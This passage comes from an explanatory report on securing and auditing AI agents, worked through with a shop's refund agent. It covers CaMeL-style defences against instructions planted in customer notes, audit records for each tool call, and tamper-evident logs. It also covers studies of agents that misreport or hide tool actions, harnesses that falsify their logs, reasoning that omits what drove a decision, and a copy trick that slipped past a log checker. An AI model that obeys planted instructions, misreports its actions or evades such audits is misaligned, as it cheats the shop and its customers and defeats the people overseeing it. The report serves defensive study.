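create_refund(order_id="A-1042", amount_eur=60)
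send_email(to=order.customer_email, about=complaint)
```

The `extract` step uses a second model, which reads the note but has no tools. If the note contains an instruction to refund another order, the second model may follow it, but it can only put odd text into `complaint` and can't add a line to the program. The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from and checks that origin against a policy before each call. A rule might allow customer text in the body of an email but never as its recipient.

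CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection, and processed nearly three times as much text. It completed fewer tasks partly because the right next step sometimes depends on what the untrusted text contains. For example, if an employee types "do what this customer asks", the first model doesn't have enough information to write a program.

The protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker. But someone has to write correct policies, and the protection doesn't stop a customer's lie from ending up in a summary that the employee believes. A misleading tool description can also still reach the first model, which has to read the descriptions to write its program. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions, also blocks planted instructions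 by tracking the flow of information instead of trying to spot them.

### Will better models be enough?

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." That December, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. By July 2026, opinion had become somewhat more optimistic. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a browser, with Anthropic's safeguards on, failed in all 129 test scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and was more excited about its resistance to these attacks than about its other scores. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, even Schneier (2026) acknowledged the progress.

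The case for relying on better models is that companies want agents for tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. Fixed plans and menus limit an agent's ability to adapt in this way, while a model can keep that ability if it understands who is entitled to ask for what. Attack success rates on comparable tests have also fallen several-fold within a year, without a redesign of the surrounding software that would have stopped agents from completing some tasks.

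Sceptics reply that a low average success rate is the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the input. The attacker needs only one text that works, and can then use it against every company running the same model. Anthropic says of its own products that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes threatens every agent that summarises it. Nobody can test all possible texts, and attacks designed for a particular defence have repeatedly defeated defences claimed to be near-perfect.

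Companies already combine least privilege with training models to rank instructions, and a January notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists both among the measures in use. Those who doubt that training is enough have the stronger argument wherever a single successful attack would be disastrous, and a better model doesn't protect against a stolen token or a server that secretly copies emails.

The risk to the shop depends partly on how much an attacker gains from one success. Suppose one planted note in a thousand worked, which is about the rate for a single attempt on Fable 5.1 in the Gray Swan benchmark. If the harness capped refunds at 200 euros, an attacker would gain at most 20 cents per order on average, and few people would bother. If the same agent could email the customer list to any address, the attack would be worthwhile even at that rate, because one success would leak the whole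 list. The shop can prevent this by having the harness fill in the recipient from the order record, so that the model never chooses where an email goes.

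## What should be recorded about each tool call?

In the earlier case, an employee types "refund whatever this customer is owed" and the agent refunds 60 euros instead of 20 on order A-1042. An accountant who notices the mistake a week later needs to know who asked for the refund, which agent and model version acted, under what authority and with what arguments, what the payment service returned, and what changed.

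A record that answers all six questions could look like this:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e5a90d24b4f6e8a3b0c9d1f2e4a67",
  "span_id": "b3a1f0c2d4e59678",
  "parent_span_id": "91d0c7e2a5b84f36",
  "tool_call_id": "call-02",
  "attempt": 1,
  "sent_at": "2026-12-05T10:01:12.410Z",
  "answered_at": "2026-12-05T10:01:13.020Z",

  "requested_by": "employee-417",
  "request": "store://chats/5521/message-1",

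  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/support",
  "agent_version": "3.8.1",
  "model_requested": "support-model",
  "model_answered": "support-model-2026-11-02",

  "token": {
    "fingerprint": "sha256:41c9e07d (shortened)",
    "issuer": "https://login.pay.example",
    "audience": "https://mcp.pay.example",
    "scope": "refunds:create"
  },
  "policy": {
    "version": "refunds-14",
    "employee_role": "senior",
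    "refunds_today": 3,
    "decision": "allow"
  },

  "tool": "create_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_eur": 60 },
  "idempotency_key": "refund-A-1042-1",
  "read_before_call": ["store://results/call-01"],

  "outcome": "success",
  "result": { "refund_id": "re-7781", "status": "paid" },
  "change": {
    "refunded_eur_before": 0,
    "refunded_eur_after": 60,
    "confirmed_by": "payment report, 2026-12-05"
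  }
}
```

The employee's number comes from the login, never from the model. The record also links to the employee's message, whose wording shows that the employee let the agent choose the amount.

The record has two model fields because a general name such as "support-model" may point to a newer version after an update. If wrong refunds began on the day `model_answered` changed, the accountant has reason to suspect the new version.

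The authority section includes the policy decision and the facts used to make it, because employee 417's role and the policy may both have changed by the time anyone investigates.

The `read_before_call` field explains the mistake by linking to the order record the agent had just read, which contains the customer's false claim that everything arrived broken. Without this field, the accountant would see a valid refund but not why the amount was wrong. Surapani and colleagues warn that such links are the most expensive part of a log to store and search, since an agent may read thousands of documents. They discuss the option of keeping full links for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest.

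A tool's reply doesn't prove that the change it reports happened. When the payment service replies "paid", the shop confirms this against the payment company's daily report. The harness should write the first part of the record before it sends the call, then add the result and the confirmation as later entries with the same `span_id`. If the harness crashes while waiting for the reply, the log still shows that a refund request may have gone out.

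### Joining records from several systems

The harness, the order database, the payment company's systems and the email server each record part of the refund, using their own log formats and clocks. To join these records, the harness generates a random trace identifier when the employee's request arrives and sends it with every call. Each system stores the identifier and passes it on.

Each operation within the trace also gets an identifier of its own, called a span ID, and records the span ID of the operation that caused it. Sorting the records by these links gives a tree:

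```
91d0c7e2a5b84f36  harness: employee's request
  5e02b7c19fa4d863  order database: read A-1042
  b3a1f0c2d4e59678  harness: create_refund
    c87f4d1e06b9a325  payment MCP server: create_refund
      2fa96b0d7c3e8154  payment API: refund re-7781
  e41d8c5a72f0b396  email server: send confirmation
```

The tree shows which operation caused which, even if the payment company's clock is two seconds slow. If the support agent hands the look-up to a second agent, the second agent's calls appear in the same tree.

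In MCP, the identifiers travel in a `_meta` field next to the tool's name and arguments:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90d24b4f6e8a3b0c9d1f2e4a67-b3a1f0c2d4e59678-01"
}
```

The four parts are a format version, the trace ID, the sender's span ID and a flag that shows whether the sender may have recorded the trace. Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) software already used this format before the specification included it in July 2026. Without a documented convention, developers might have chosen different names for the same field, and a server looking for one name would miss the other. The convention also covers `baggage`, which carries extra values from system to system. The shop should keep employee names and customer details out of `baggage`, because every company along the route can read them.

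The convention sets the identifier's format but does not require the payment company to store it. If the company doesn't store it, the accountant can still match the two companies' records by refund number. The tree will also be incomplete if one company deletes its logs after 30 days and the investigation starts on day 40. A trace identifier is not proof of anything, because any program can copy one into its requests.

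### OpenTelemetry and the end of MCP's own logging

The formats for `traceparent` and `baggage` come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common ways for programs to report what they are doing, uses both. Its conventions for AI include a standard record for a tool call, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out, and records for the agent around it, which are in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. They answer only some of the accountant's questions:

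| Question | What the standard records contain |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | A conversation ID, but no field for the person |
| Which agent and model? | The agent's ID, name and version, and the models requested and used |
| Under what authority? | No field |
| With what arguments? | The arguments, if the shop turns this on |
| What came back? | The type of any error, and the result of a successful call if the shop turns this on |
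| What changed? | No field |

With the default settings, the record of the wrong refund would show that `create_refund` ran without an error, but not the amount, the order or the employee. The shop can add its own fields for these, but another company's tools won't be able to interpret them.

Engineers mainly use such records to find slow or broken programs, so this is less of a defect than it looks. For the same reason, they often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to measure speed but may not include a particular refund. The shop has to exempt tool calls from sampling or write a separate audit log that uses the same trace IDs.

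The conventions are also unfinished, so the field names may still change. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026, are still marked "Development", and had no official release as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software company TrueFoundry.

The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated the protocol's logging feature, which lets a server send messages to the client. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that the feature duplicated mature tools and made every client and server more complicated for little benefit. Local servers should now write to standard error, and others should use OpenTelemetry. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the feature can be removed from the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, so the version planned for March 2027 should still include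 it.

The shop loses little evidence through this change, because the server's operator wrote those messages and a dishonest operator could leave out any mention of blind-copying each email. But Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a guide for Python programmers, says that nothing in the protocol replaces the feature. An outside server's OpenTelemetry records stay with its operator unless the two companies arrange to share them, so a shop that wants them should probably ask before it signs a contract.

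### Why the payment service's log is not enough

The payment company keeps its own log, and its entry for the wrong refund might look like this:

```
10:01:12  refund created  order=A-1042  amount=60.00 EUR  user=employee-417
```

If employee 417 had logged in to the payment website and typed 60 by mistake, the entry could be identical. The accountant would blame the employee and never look for the customer's note. With a service account, the entry would not name the employee. The July version of MCP recommends that clients name themselves in every request, which would at least show that the shop's harness was involved. However, that name is self-reported and doesn't identify the employee.

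Surapani and colleagues describe an attribution gap, in which a request has a valid credential and passes every check but nobody can trace it to a task that a person approved. Token claims that name both the employee and the agent would narrow the gap if the payment company read and stored them.

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, which found that only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. They suggest that accountability is therefore missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That overstates the finding, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments would also fall outside the 28%.

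The payment company's log is still valuable because the shop's agent cannot alter it, which makes it independent evidence that the money moved, when it moved, and how much. The shop has to record the reason for the payment in its own log.

### Failed, refused and retried calls

The log should include refused calls as well as successful ones, because refusals can give early warning of problems. When the refund policy blocked the planted refund on order A-1077, no money moved, so the payment company has no entry for it. The shop's record of the refusal is the only evidence that someone used a customer's note to try to trigger a payment. Ten refusals in a week that all lead back to notes from new accounts suggest an attack, while repeated refusals of employees trying to refund two orders at once suggest that the policy is too strict.

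Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar invitation that asks for salary details. The record of the refused call contains the rule that matched, the redacted arguments and the untrusted sources behind the request, so the user can review the refusal and dispute it. An organization that relied only on OpenTelemetry's tool record might have no such entry, because that record describes a tool's execution and a refused call never runs.

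The log should include failed calls, because a call can take effect even when it is reported as a failure. For example, a payment call that times out may have moved the money before the connection dropped. The log should keep the full error message as well as the error type, because "card expired" and "refund already exists" require different responses.

Retries are easy to miscount. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a client that loses the connection before the reply arrives to send the call again as a new request with a new ID, so two attempts at one refund look like two unrelated requests. The worked record therefore gives both attempts the same `tool_call_id` and numbers each one. The record should also include the idempotency key, which lets the payment service recognise a repeat. If two attempts have different keys, the accountant should check whether the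 customer was paid twice.

### What to leave out

Anyone who steals a complete log of tool calls also gets any secrets it contains. Cloudflare's stolen support cases contained access tokens, and a log of a support agent's tool results would have contained the same text. OpenTelemetry advises against recording model inputs and outputs by default. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace.

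Passwords, access tokens and full card numbers should never enter the log. For other sensitive values, the shop has three main options:

| Method | What the log contains | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | A marker such as "[email removed]" | The value is gone for good, and refunds to one customer no longer look connected |
| Hashing | A fingerprint of the value | The investigator can compare values but cannot read them |
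| Restricted access | A reference to the full value in a separate store | Someone has to approve access, and the store itself may be stolen |

Redaction works well for fields with a known format but is unreliable for free text, where a filter that removes card numbers may miss a password in the middle of a complaint.

Hashing protects a value only if nobody can guess it. An access token is long and random, so the worked record can safely include its hash. The payment company can compute the same hash to confirm which token the agent used. But email addresses are easy to guess, and anyone with the shop's customer list could hash every address on it and look for matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret, and it still shows that five refunds went to the same customer.

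A hash of the customer's note would let the accountant confirm that the note now in the database is the one the agent read. If the customer has since edited the note, the hash would show that it changed but not the original words, which caused the wrong refund. The note therefore belongs in the restricted store. The order number and the amount can stay readable, since an investigator needs them constantly and they reveal little on their own.

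Privacy law complicates logging. A keyed hash of an email address usually still counts as personal data in the EU, because the shop can link it back to a person. Surapani and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't specify the minimum records a company must keep to account for an agent's actions. They describe research on cryptographic proofs that show an action was properly authorised without revealing who authorised it, but how to do this for chains of several agents remains unsolved.

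### Does the model's reasoning belong in the log?

Many models write some reasoning before they call a tool. In the refund example, the reasoning might read "the customer reports that all items arrived broken, so the full 60 euros is due", and the accountant would know right away to check the note.

A model's reasoning can suggest why it made a tool call, but doesn't prove the cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models hints that changed their answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. That model is old and the rate may be different now, but the result shows that reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning.

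Explanations that a model writes afterwards are even weaker evidence of why it made a call. The title of Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion includes "It Confessed in Writing", but the model wrote that confession from the text of the conversation after the database was gone. The confession may be accurate, but it is not a record of what led to the request.

The shop can test a suspected cause by running the same model version on the same input several times with the customer's note and several times without it. If the agent refunds 60 euros only when the note is present, the note is very probably the cause. This test requires the full input and the model's settings, so recording them is more useful than recording the reasoning alone. The provider must also still offer that model version.

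A reasonable compromise is to keep the reasoning in the restricted store, label it as text from the model, and never use it to fill in fields such as the employee or the permission.

### What official documents ask for

In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues treat logging as an open problem. They want a log to link each action to the agent that took it and to show the outcome. They ask industry how agents can log "their actions and intent" so that nobody can tamper with the record, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. Intent is the hardest of these to record. For example, a signature can show that employee 417 approved a task, but not that the employee meant to pay out 60 euros.

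Other governments have published broader expectations. Surapani and colleagues note that Singapore's framework for AI agents lists traceability and auditability as requirements, and China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 calls on operators to keep logs of system and user activity. A shop that handles card data must also meet the audit requirements of PCI DSS, an older card industry security standard designed for single applications rather than chains of agents.

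The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

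These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

An agent that only refunds orders is unlikely to count as high-risk. If the shop used the same agent to rank job applicants, it probably would. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks even in sensitive areas, but never systems that profile people. For most high-risk systems, it doesn't specify which fields a log must contain, but the log must make the system's operation traceable.

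## How can a log be protected against the agent it describes?

The shop's record of the mistaken 60-euro refund is only as reliable as the harness that wrote it. An intruder who controls the harness, or an administrator with access to its files, could change the amount to 20 euros, delete the record or add a refund that never happened. An agent that can run commands on the same machine could also do this.

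A harness can also lose records without any tampering. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent three, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the saved records still looked complete. Dai and colleagues also had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

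A refund log needs three properties, which are easy to confuse:

| Property | How the log could lack it |
|---|---|
| Entries are unaltered | Someone changes 60 euros to 20 after the harness has written the entry |
| No entry is missing | The harness makes a refund and never writes it down |
| Entries are true | The harness writes "paid" for a refund that the payment service refused |

A tamper-evident log, which lets a reader detect later changes, provides only the first.

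### Linking each record to the one before

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. Each record contains the hash of the previous record, and its own hash covers both its contents and that earlier hash:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256( contents(n) + hash(n-1) )
```

Here are three records from the refund, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

```
1  read_order     A-1042           previous 0000   hash 7b21
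2  create_refund  A-1042  60 EUR   previous 7b21   hash c94e
3  send_email     A-1042           previous c94e   hash 18fa
```

If someone changes 60 to 20 in record 2, an auditor who recomputes the record's hash gets `5d03` instead of the stored `c94e`. If the forger also updates the stored hash, it won't match the previous hash in record 3, which is still `c94e`.

The forger can repair that too, because anyone can compute a hash:

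```
1  read_order     A-1042           previous 0000   hash 7b21
2  create_refund  A-1042  20 EUR   previous 7b21   hash 5d03
3  send_email     A-1042           previous 5d03   hash e6b7
```

Every link is correct again, and the only sign of the change is that the chain now ends in `e6b7` instead of `18fa`. The shop can detect it only if somebody outside the forger's reach kept a copy of `18fa`. That person should also keep the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening genetic-engineering agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so if the forger deletes record 3, the first two still pass every check.

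An intact hash chain can still contain false records. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, another coding harness, and made it falsify its log as it ran. Aider left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs because the records were already false when aider hashed them.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that a stronger seal on the log would not help. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, including its signatures, so anyone who reads only that log must reach the same conclusion about both. The conclusion that every email had approval would be wrong in the second version,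 so the log can't justify it. An auditor therefore needs a record that the agent doesn't write.

### Receipts signed by the harness

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tackles a narrower problem, a model that misreports what its tools did. For a refund, the procedure has four steps:

1. The harness sends the refund request and receives the result.
2. It writes a receipt with a unique number, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the arguments and result. It then computes a code from these fields with a secret key.
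3. The model gets the result and the receipt number, but not the key. It writes its answer and labels each claim with the receipt that supports it.
4. A separate program compares the claims with the receipts before the employee reads the answer.

Basu tested this on 1,800 synthetic scenarios, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. The program caught 94.2% of claims about calls that never ran, wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers, and added about 12 milliseconds. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their separate rates average 87%.

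Real answers may be harder to check than synthetic ones. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a similar system in which a separate program between the harness and the tool servers holds the key. Maxwell tested it on 60 answers from two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3.5 30B. It caught 25 of the 26 answers with unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 good ones. A support desk would probably switch off a checker that flagged more than a third of correct answers.

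Basu's design assumes that the harness can be trusted. A compromised harness has the key, so it can sign a receipt for a refund that never happened. The receipts are also weak evidence in a dispute with a customer, because the same key creates and checks the code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' calls from a separate machine, has the same weakness. The operator can rely on its codes, but they would not convince an outsider who suspects the operator of forging them. Maxwell uses public-key signatures instead, which an outsider can check but not forge.

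Basu's signature formula also leaves out the number of results and the facts extracted from them, although the text says the signature covers the number. Someone with access to stored receipts could therefore change a refund's amount in the extracted facts without invalidating the signature. The shop would detect the change only if it had kept the original result and compared it with the signed hash.

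### Receipts signed by the payment service

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a call sign the receipt. The agent's access token would contain the shop's public encryption key. Someone outside the harness's reach, such as the shop's accountant, would hold the matching private key.

After making the refund, the payment service writes a receipt with the outcome, the time, and hashes of the arguments and result. It encrypts the receipt with the shop's key, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log whose operator cannot alter or remove entries unnoticed. The accountant later searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures, and decrypts the contents.

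The shop no longer has to trust its own harness, but it must trust the payment company and the security of that company's signing key. Figuera reports no detection rate. In tests of the protocol's software, named Sello, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time to reach a public log. Each receipt was 467 bytes.

An agent that never calls a participating service leaves no receipts, so it could move money through another company unseen. A dishonest service can also sign a false or incomplete receipt. The operator of the fake `postmark-mcp` server could have signed a receipt for every email without mentioning the secret copy.

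The accountant may also miss some receipts. A log operator could return ten matching receipts and withhold ten more, and the ten it returned would pass every check. Publishing receipts in several logs makes withholding harder. Searching for receipts also requires the token, and a harness that hides a refund might hide the token it used, so the accountant should get the list of tokens from the payment company's login server. A receipt contains only a hash of the amount, so the payment company would need to put the refund number in an optional field to make the receipt easy to use.

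### Anchoring the chain outside the company

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that leaves the log with the company but publishes fingerprints (hashes) of it. The recorder intercepts each tool call and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 events, it hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. It combines this final hash with the one it published for the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can rewrite.

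To prove that the refund record is genuine, the shop gives an auditor the record and about seven other hashes from the tree. The auditor recomputes the published hash from these, without seeing the other 99 events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The full system caught every attack. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten changes and nine of ten deletions, missing the final event in both cases because no later record pointed to it. It caught no forks, in which a company keeps two valid versions of its log and shows each to different people.

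Recording each event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At assumed prices, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

An intruder can still rewrite a batch until the shop publishes it. An agent that handles 20 refunds a day makes about 60 calls, so a batch of 100 would take more than a day and a half to fill. The shop should publish at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a full batch. At the same assumed prices, publishing every five minutes would cost about 66 cents a day on the cheaper network.

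The design works only if the recorder wrote the entry accurately and someone keeps the records, since the blockchain holds only their hashes. It doesn't detect calls that bypass the recorder or false entries written after an intruder takes over.

A blockchain is mainly useful when the sides in a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain enough if the storage prevents overwriting. A small shop could also email the latest hash and entry count to its outside accountant every evening.

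### Two lies about a refund

Suppose the agent says it has refunded 60 euros, but no refund went out. In a second case, it makes the refund and hides it. The outcome depends on whether only the model's answer is false or the harness has falsified the records as well. The table follows from the designs, since nobody has tested all three on the same cases:

| What happens | Tool Receipts | Notarized Agents | Agent Flight Recorder |
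|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a refund | Caught, because no receipt matches | The payment company's receipt is missing | Caught if someone compares the answer with the log |
| The harness also invents a record | Missed, because the harness can sign it | The payment company's receipt is still missing | Missed, because the false entry gets a valid anchor |
| The model hides a real refund | Caught, because a receipt has no matching claim | Caught by the payment company's receipt | Caught if someone compares the answer with the log |
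| The harness also leaves out the record | Missed | Caught by the payment company's receipt | Missed, unless the harness deletes the record after anchoring |

Only a signed receipt from the payment service can expose a dishonest harness, because the harness can't forge the service's signature. A missing receipt is weaker evidence, because the service may have failed to publish it or the log may have failed to return it. Under Zhao's rules, an auditor may treat a missing entry as a violation only when the record that should contain it is complete for the relevant period.

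### Why would a payment company sign receipts?

Figuera admits that services currently have no reason to issue these receipts and puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The payment company would have to build and maintain the system, and each receipt would give the shop evidence to use against the company in a dispute. Computing time is hardly an obstacle, since signing takes less than a millisecond.

Figuera suggests three possible incentives for services to issue receipts: a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only when a receipt is issued, and customers who pay more for services that provide receipts. The legal incentive looks weak for now. Zhao notes that the EU AI Act's logging rule doesn't specify who should write the records, so it gives outside services no clear duty to sign anything.

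x402, a protocol for charging for individual web requests, is a partial precedent for the second and third incentives. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, a seller can choose to issue a signed receipt after each successful paid request. In return, the seller gets evidence for disputes and "verified purchase" reviews. The receipt contains the web address, the payer, the payment network and the time, but not the amount or the content of the reply. It would therefore show that the shop paid for a request, but not that a customer received 60 euros.

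Several people are also drafting common receipt formats. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) describes receipts for MCP calls. A proxy typically issues them, so the shop would have to rely on whoever runs the proxy. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) lets the caller add a second signature to the same record. Both are individual proposals, and neither shows that any payment company plans to take part.

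The shop may be able to get proof without the payment company's cooperation. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses an independent notary to certify what a service sent over an encrypted web connection. The service doesn't have to change anything, and a call typically takes less than three times as long as usual. However, the shop has to trust the notary, and a dishonest harness can still hide a refund by withholding the proof of it.

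### A second record that the shop can keep

Dai and colleagues placed a program outside the harness to log everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with every process started and file changed. They then checked the harness's own record against this log for events that were missing and for events that had been made up, which appeared only in the harness's record.

With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records from coding tasks run with GPT-5.5 and flagged none of the 84 clean ones. Careful reading is much less reliable. In an earlier set of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed 49% of altered records when it had only the harness's version, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

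An attacking model that knew the rules found one gap. It copied a genuine sentence to another place in the record, and all 35 such copies passed. A refund log with the same gap would let a harness list one real refund twice. Dai and colleagues closed the gap by letting each outside entry match only one entry in the record, and all 50 of the attacker's further attempts failed.

A harness's false records are harder to detect if it also gives the model false results, such as "paid" after the payment service has refused. The log of the model's traffic then contains the false result too. In an equivalent coding test, the harness changed failed test results to passes. In all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, only the log of processes revealed the change.

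The shop already checks refunds against the payment company's daily report, and it can also check emails against the mail server's log. It should check that every call in the agent's log has a matching outside entry and that every outside entry has a matching call. This works best if the agent has its own account. In an example Zhao constructed, a signed agent log lists three emails and the mail server lists four, but people share the agent's account, so the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth.

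## How are tool failures simulated to test agents?

A shop that compares its records finds a bad refund only after it has happened. To find weaknesses earlier, testers can use fault injection, deliberately causing a controlled failure and observing how the system responds. Engineers have tested ordinary software this way for decades. With an agent, testers also need to check whether the account it writes of what happened is accurate.

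### The parts of a test

A fault-injection test has to specify where the fault enters, what kind of fault it is, how long it lasts and how to score the result. One test of the refund agent might look like this:

```
task      refund 60 euros on order A-1042
where     the payment service's reply to create_refund
what      the reply reads "paid", but no money has moved
how long  this call only
score     what the agent tells the employee, and what the
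          payment service's records contain afterwards
```

Most tests put the fault in a tool's reply, but some take other approaches. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) mention AgentChaos, which disrupts the connection to the language model, and MCP-Atlas, which injects no faults and relies on real servers to fail on their own. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses real files, a real database and a local web server in a sandbox, on the grounds that simulated tools with canned error messages don't produce realistic faults.

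A tester can simulate a tool failure with a small program between the agent and the tool that changes the tool's replies. The tester also has to decide what the tool actually did, since a refund call that times out may still have moved the money.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault clears by itself, so trying again may work. A permanent fault lasts until somebody repairs it, so the agent should stop and tell the employee. An intermittent fault comes and goes. The agent often can't tell from one error message which kind it is.

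Testers can measure usefulness by checking whether the customer got the money, but to measure safety they have to check what state the shop ended up in and whether the employee knows about it. If the payment service is down, an agent that reports this honestly fails the usefulness test but passes the safety test.

### Announced and silent failures

Some tool failures come with an error message, but others return a normal-looking reply with wrong content. Suppose a colleague refunded an order this morning, but the database returns yesterday's copy of the record. The agent sees no refund and issues a second one, and no program reports an error.

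In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice tool failures with and without an error message. The 1,920 trials used six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, all well behind the current best. Three of the four simulated faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. The fourth changed the tool's reply without an error message, for example by altering a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

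Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silent fault. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so the 58.8% probably includes some false alarms that happened to be right. Detection rates for the three faults with error messages were within one percentage point of each other, even though each calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a reply.

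Adding an instruction to check every result did little to help two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, which still detected about 60% of silent faults. Models that reasoned before answering changed their plans more often after a fault than their non-reasoning counterparts, but their detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower and they recovered no more often.

### ToolEmu: a language model plays the tools

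Building a realistic test environment takes a lot of work because someone has to write a fake version of each tool, such as a bank, a mail server or a smart lock. In 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues avoided this with ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 simulated the tools. When the agent called a banking tool, GPT-4 wrote a plausible reply from the bank. Another language model then read the whole exchange and judged how risky the agent's actions had been and, separately, how helpful they were.

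*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolEmu's 144 test cases, which cover 36 sets of tools, including payments, health records and traffic control. In each case, a well-meaning user leaves out something important, such as which of two people with similar names should get access to a house. An adversarial version of the emulator also sets up the circumstances in which a careless agent is most likely to do harm.

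Testing an agent with ToolEmu took about 15 minutes, compared with 8 hours in a real environment, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). ToolEmu also let testers try dangerous tools without risk. Even the safest agent at the time failed in 23.9% of cases.

However, the emulator itself may cause some of the failures. Only 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged were confirmed as real risks. The judge can also be a problem. Bonagiri and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to score 12 models, including itself.

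Emulation remains doubtful even with newer models. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the current state of a system, a tool's code and one call to that tool. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and the system's new state. The predicted state was right at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something.

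Worse, the emulator's reply was often perfect when its state was wrong. For four of the models, this happened in 50 to 64% of the failures on calls that changed three or more things. In a refund test, an emulated payment service could correctly return "paid" but fail to record the refund. If the agent later looked up the order, found no refund and paid again, the tester would blame the agent for the emulator's mistake.

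These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the models ran without their reasoning modes, predictions had to match exactly, and some values, such as timestamps, were impossible to predict. Still, a tester who wants to know whether money moved twice needs an ordinary program to track the balances. A language model is better suited to suggesting situations to test.

### AgentCheck: change one reply and keep the rest

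An agent may fail in a test because of the injected fault, or because a server was slow or a search result changed overnight. AgentCheck, which Mazumder and Lia published in July 2026, tries to rule out these other causes. It runs the agent once with working tools and records every tool reply. Then it runs the same task again, playing back the recorded replies but changing exactly one. If the agent behaves differently, the changed reply is the likely reason.

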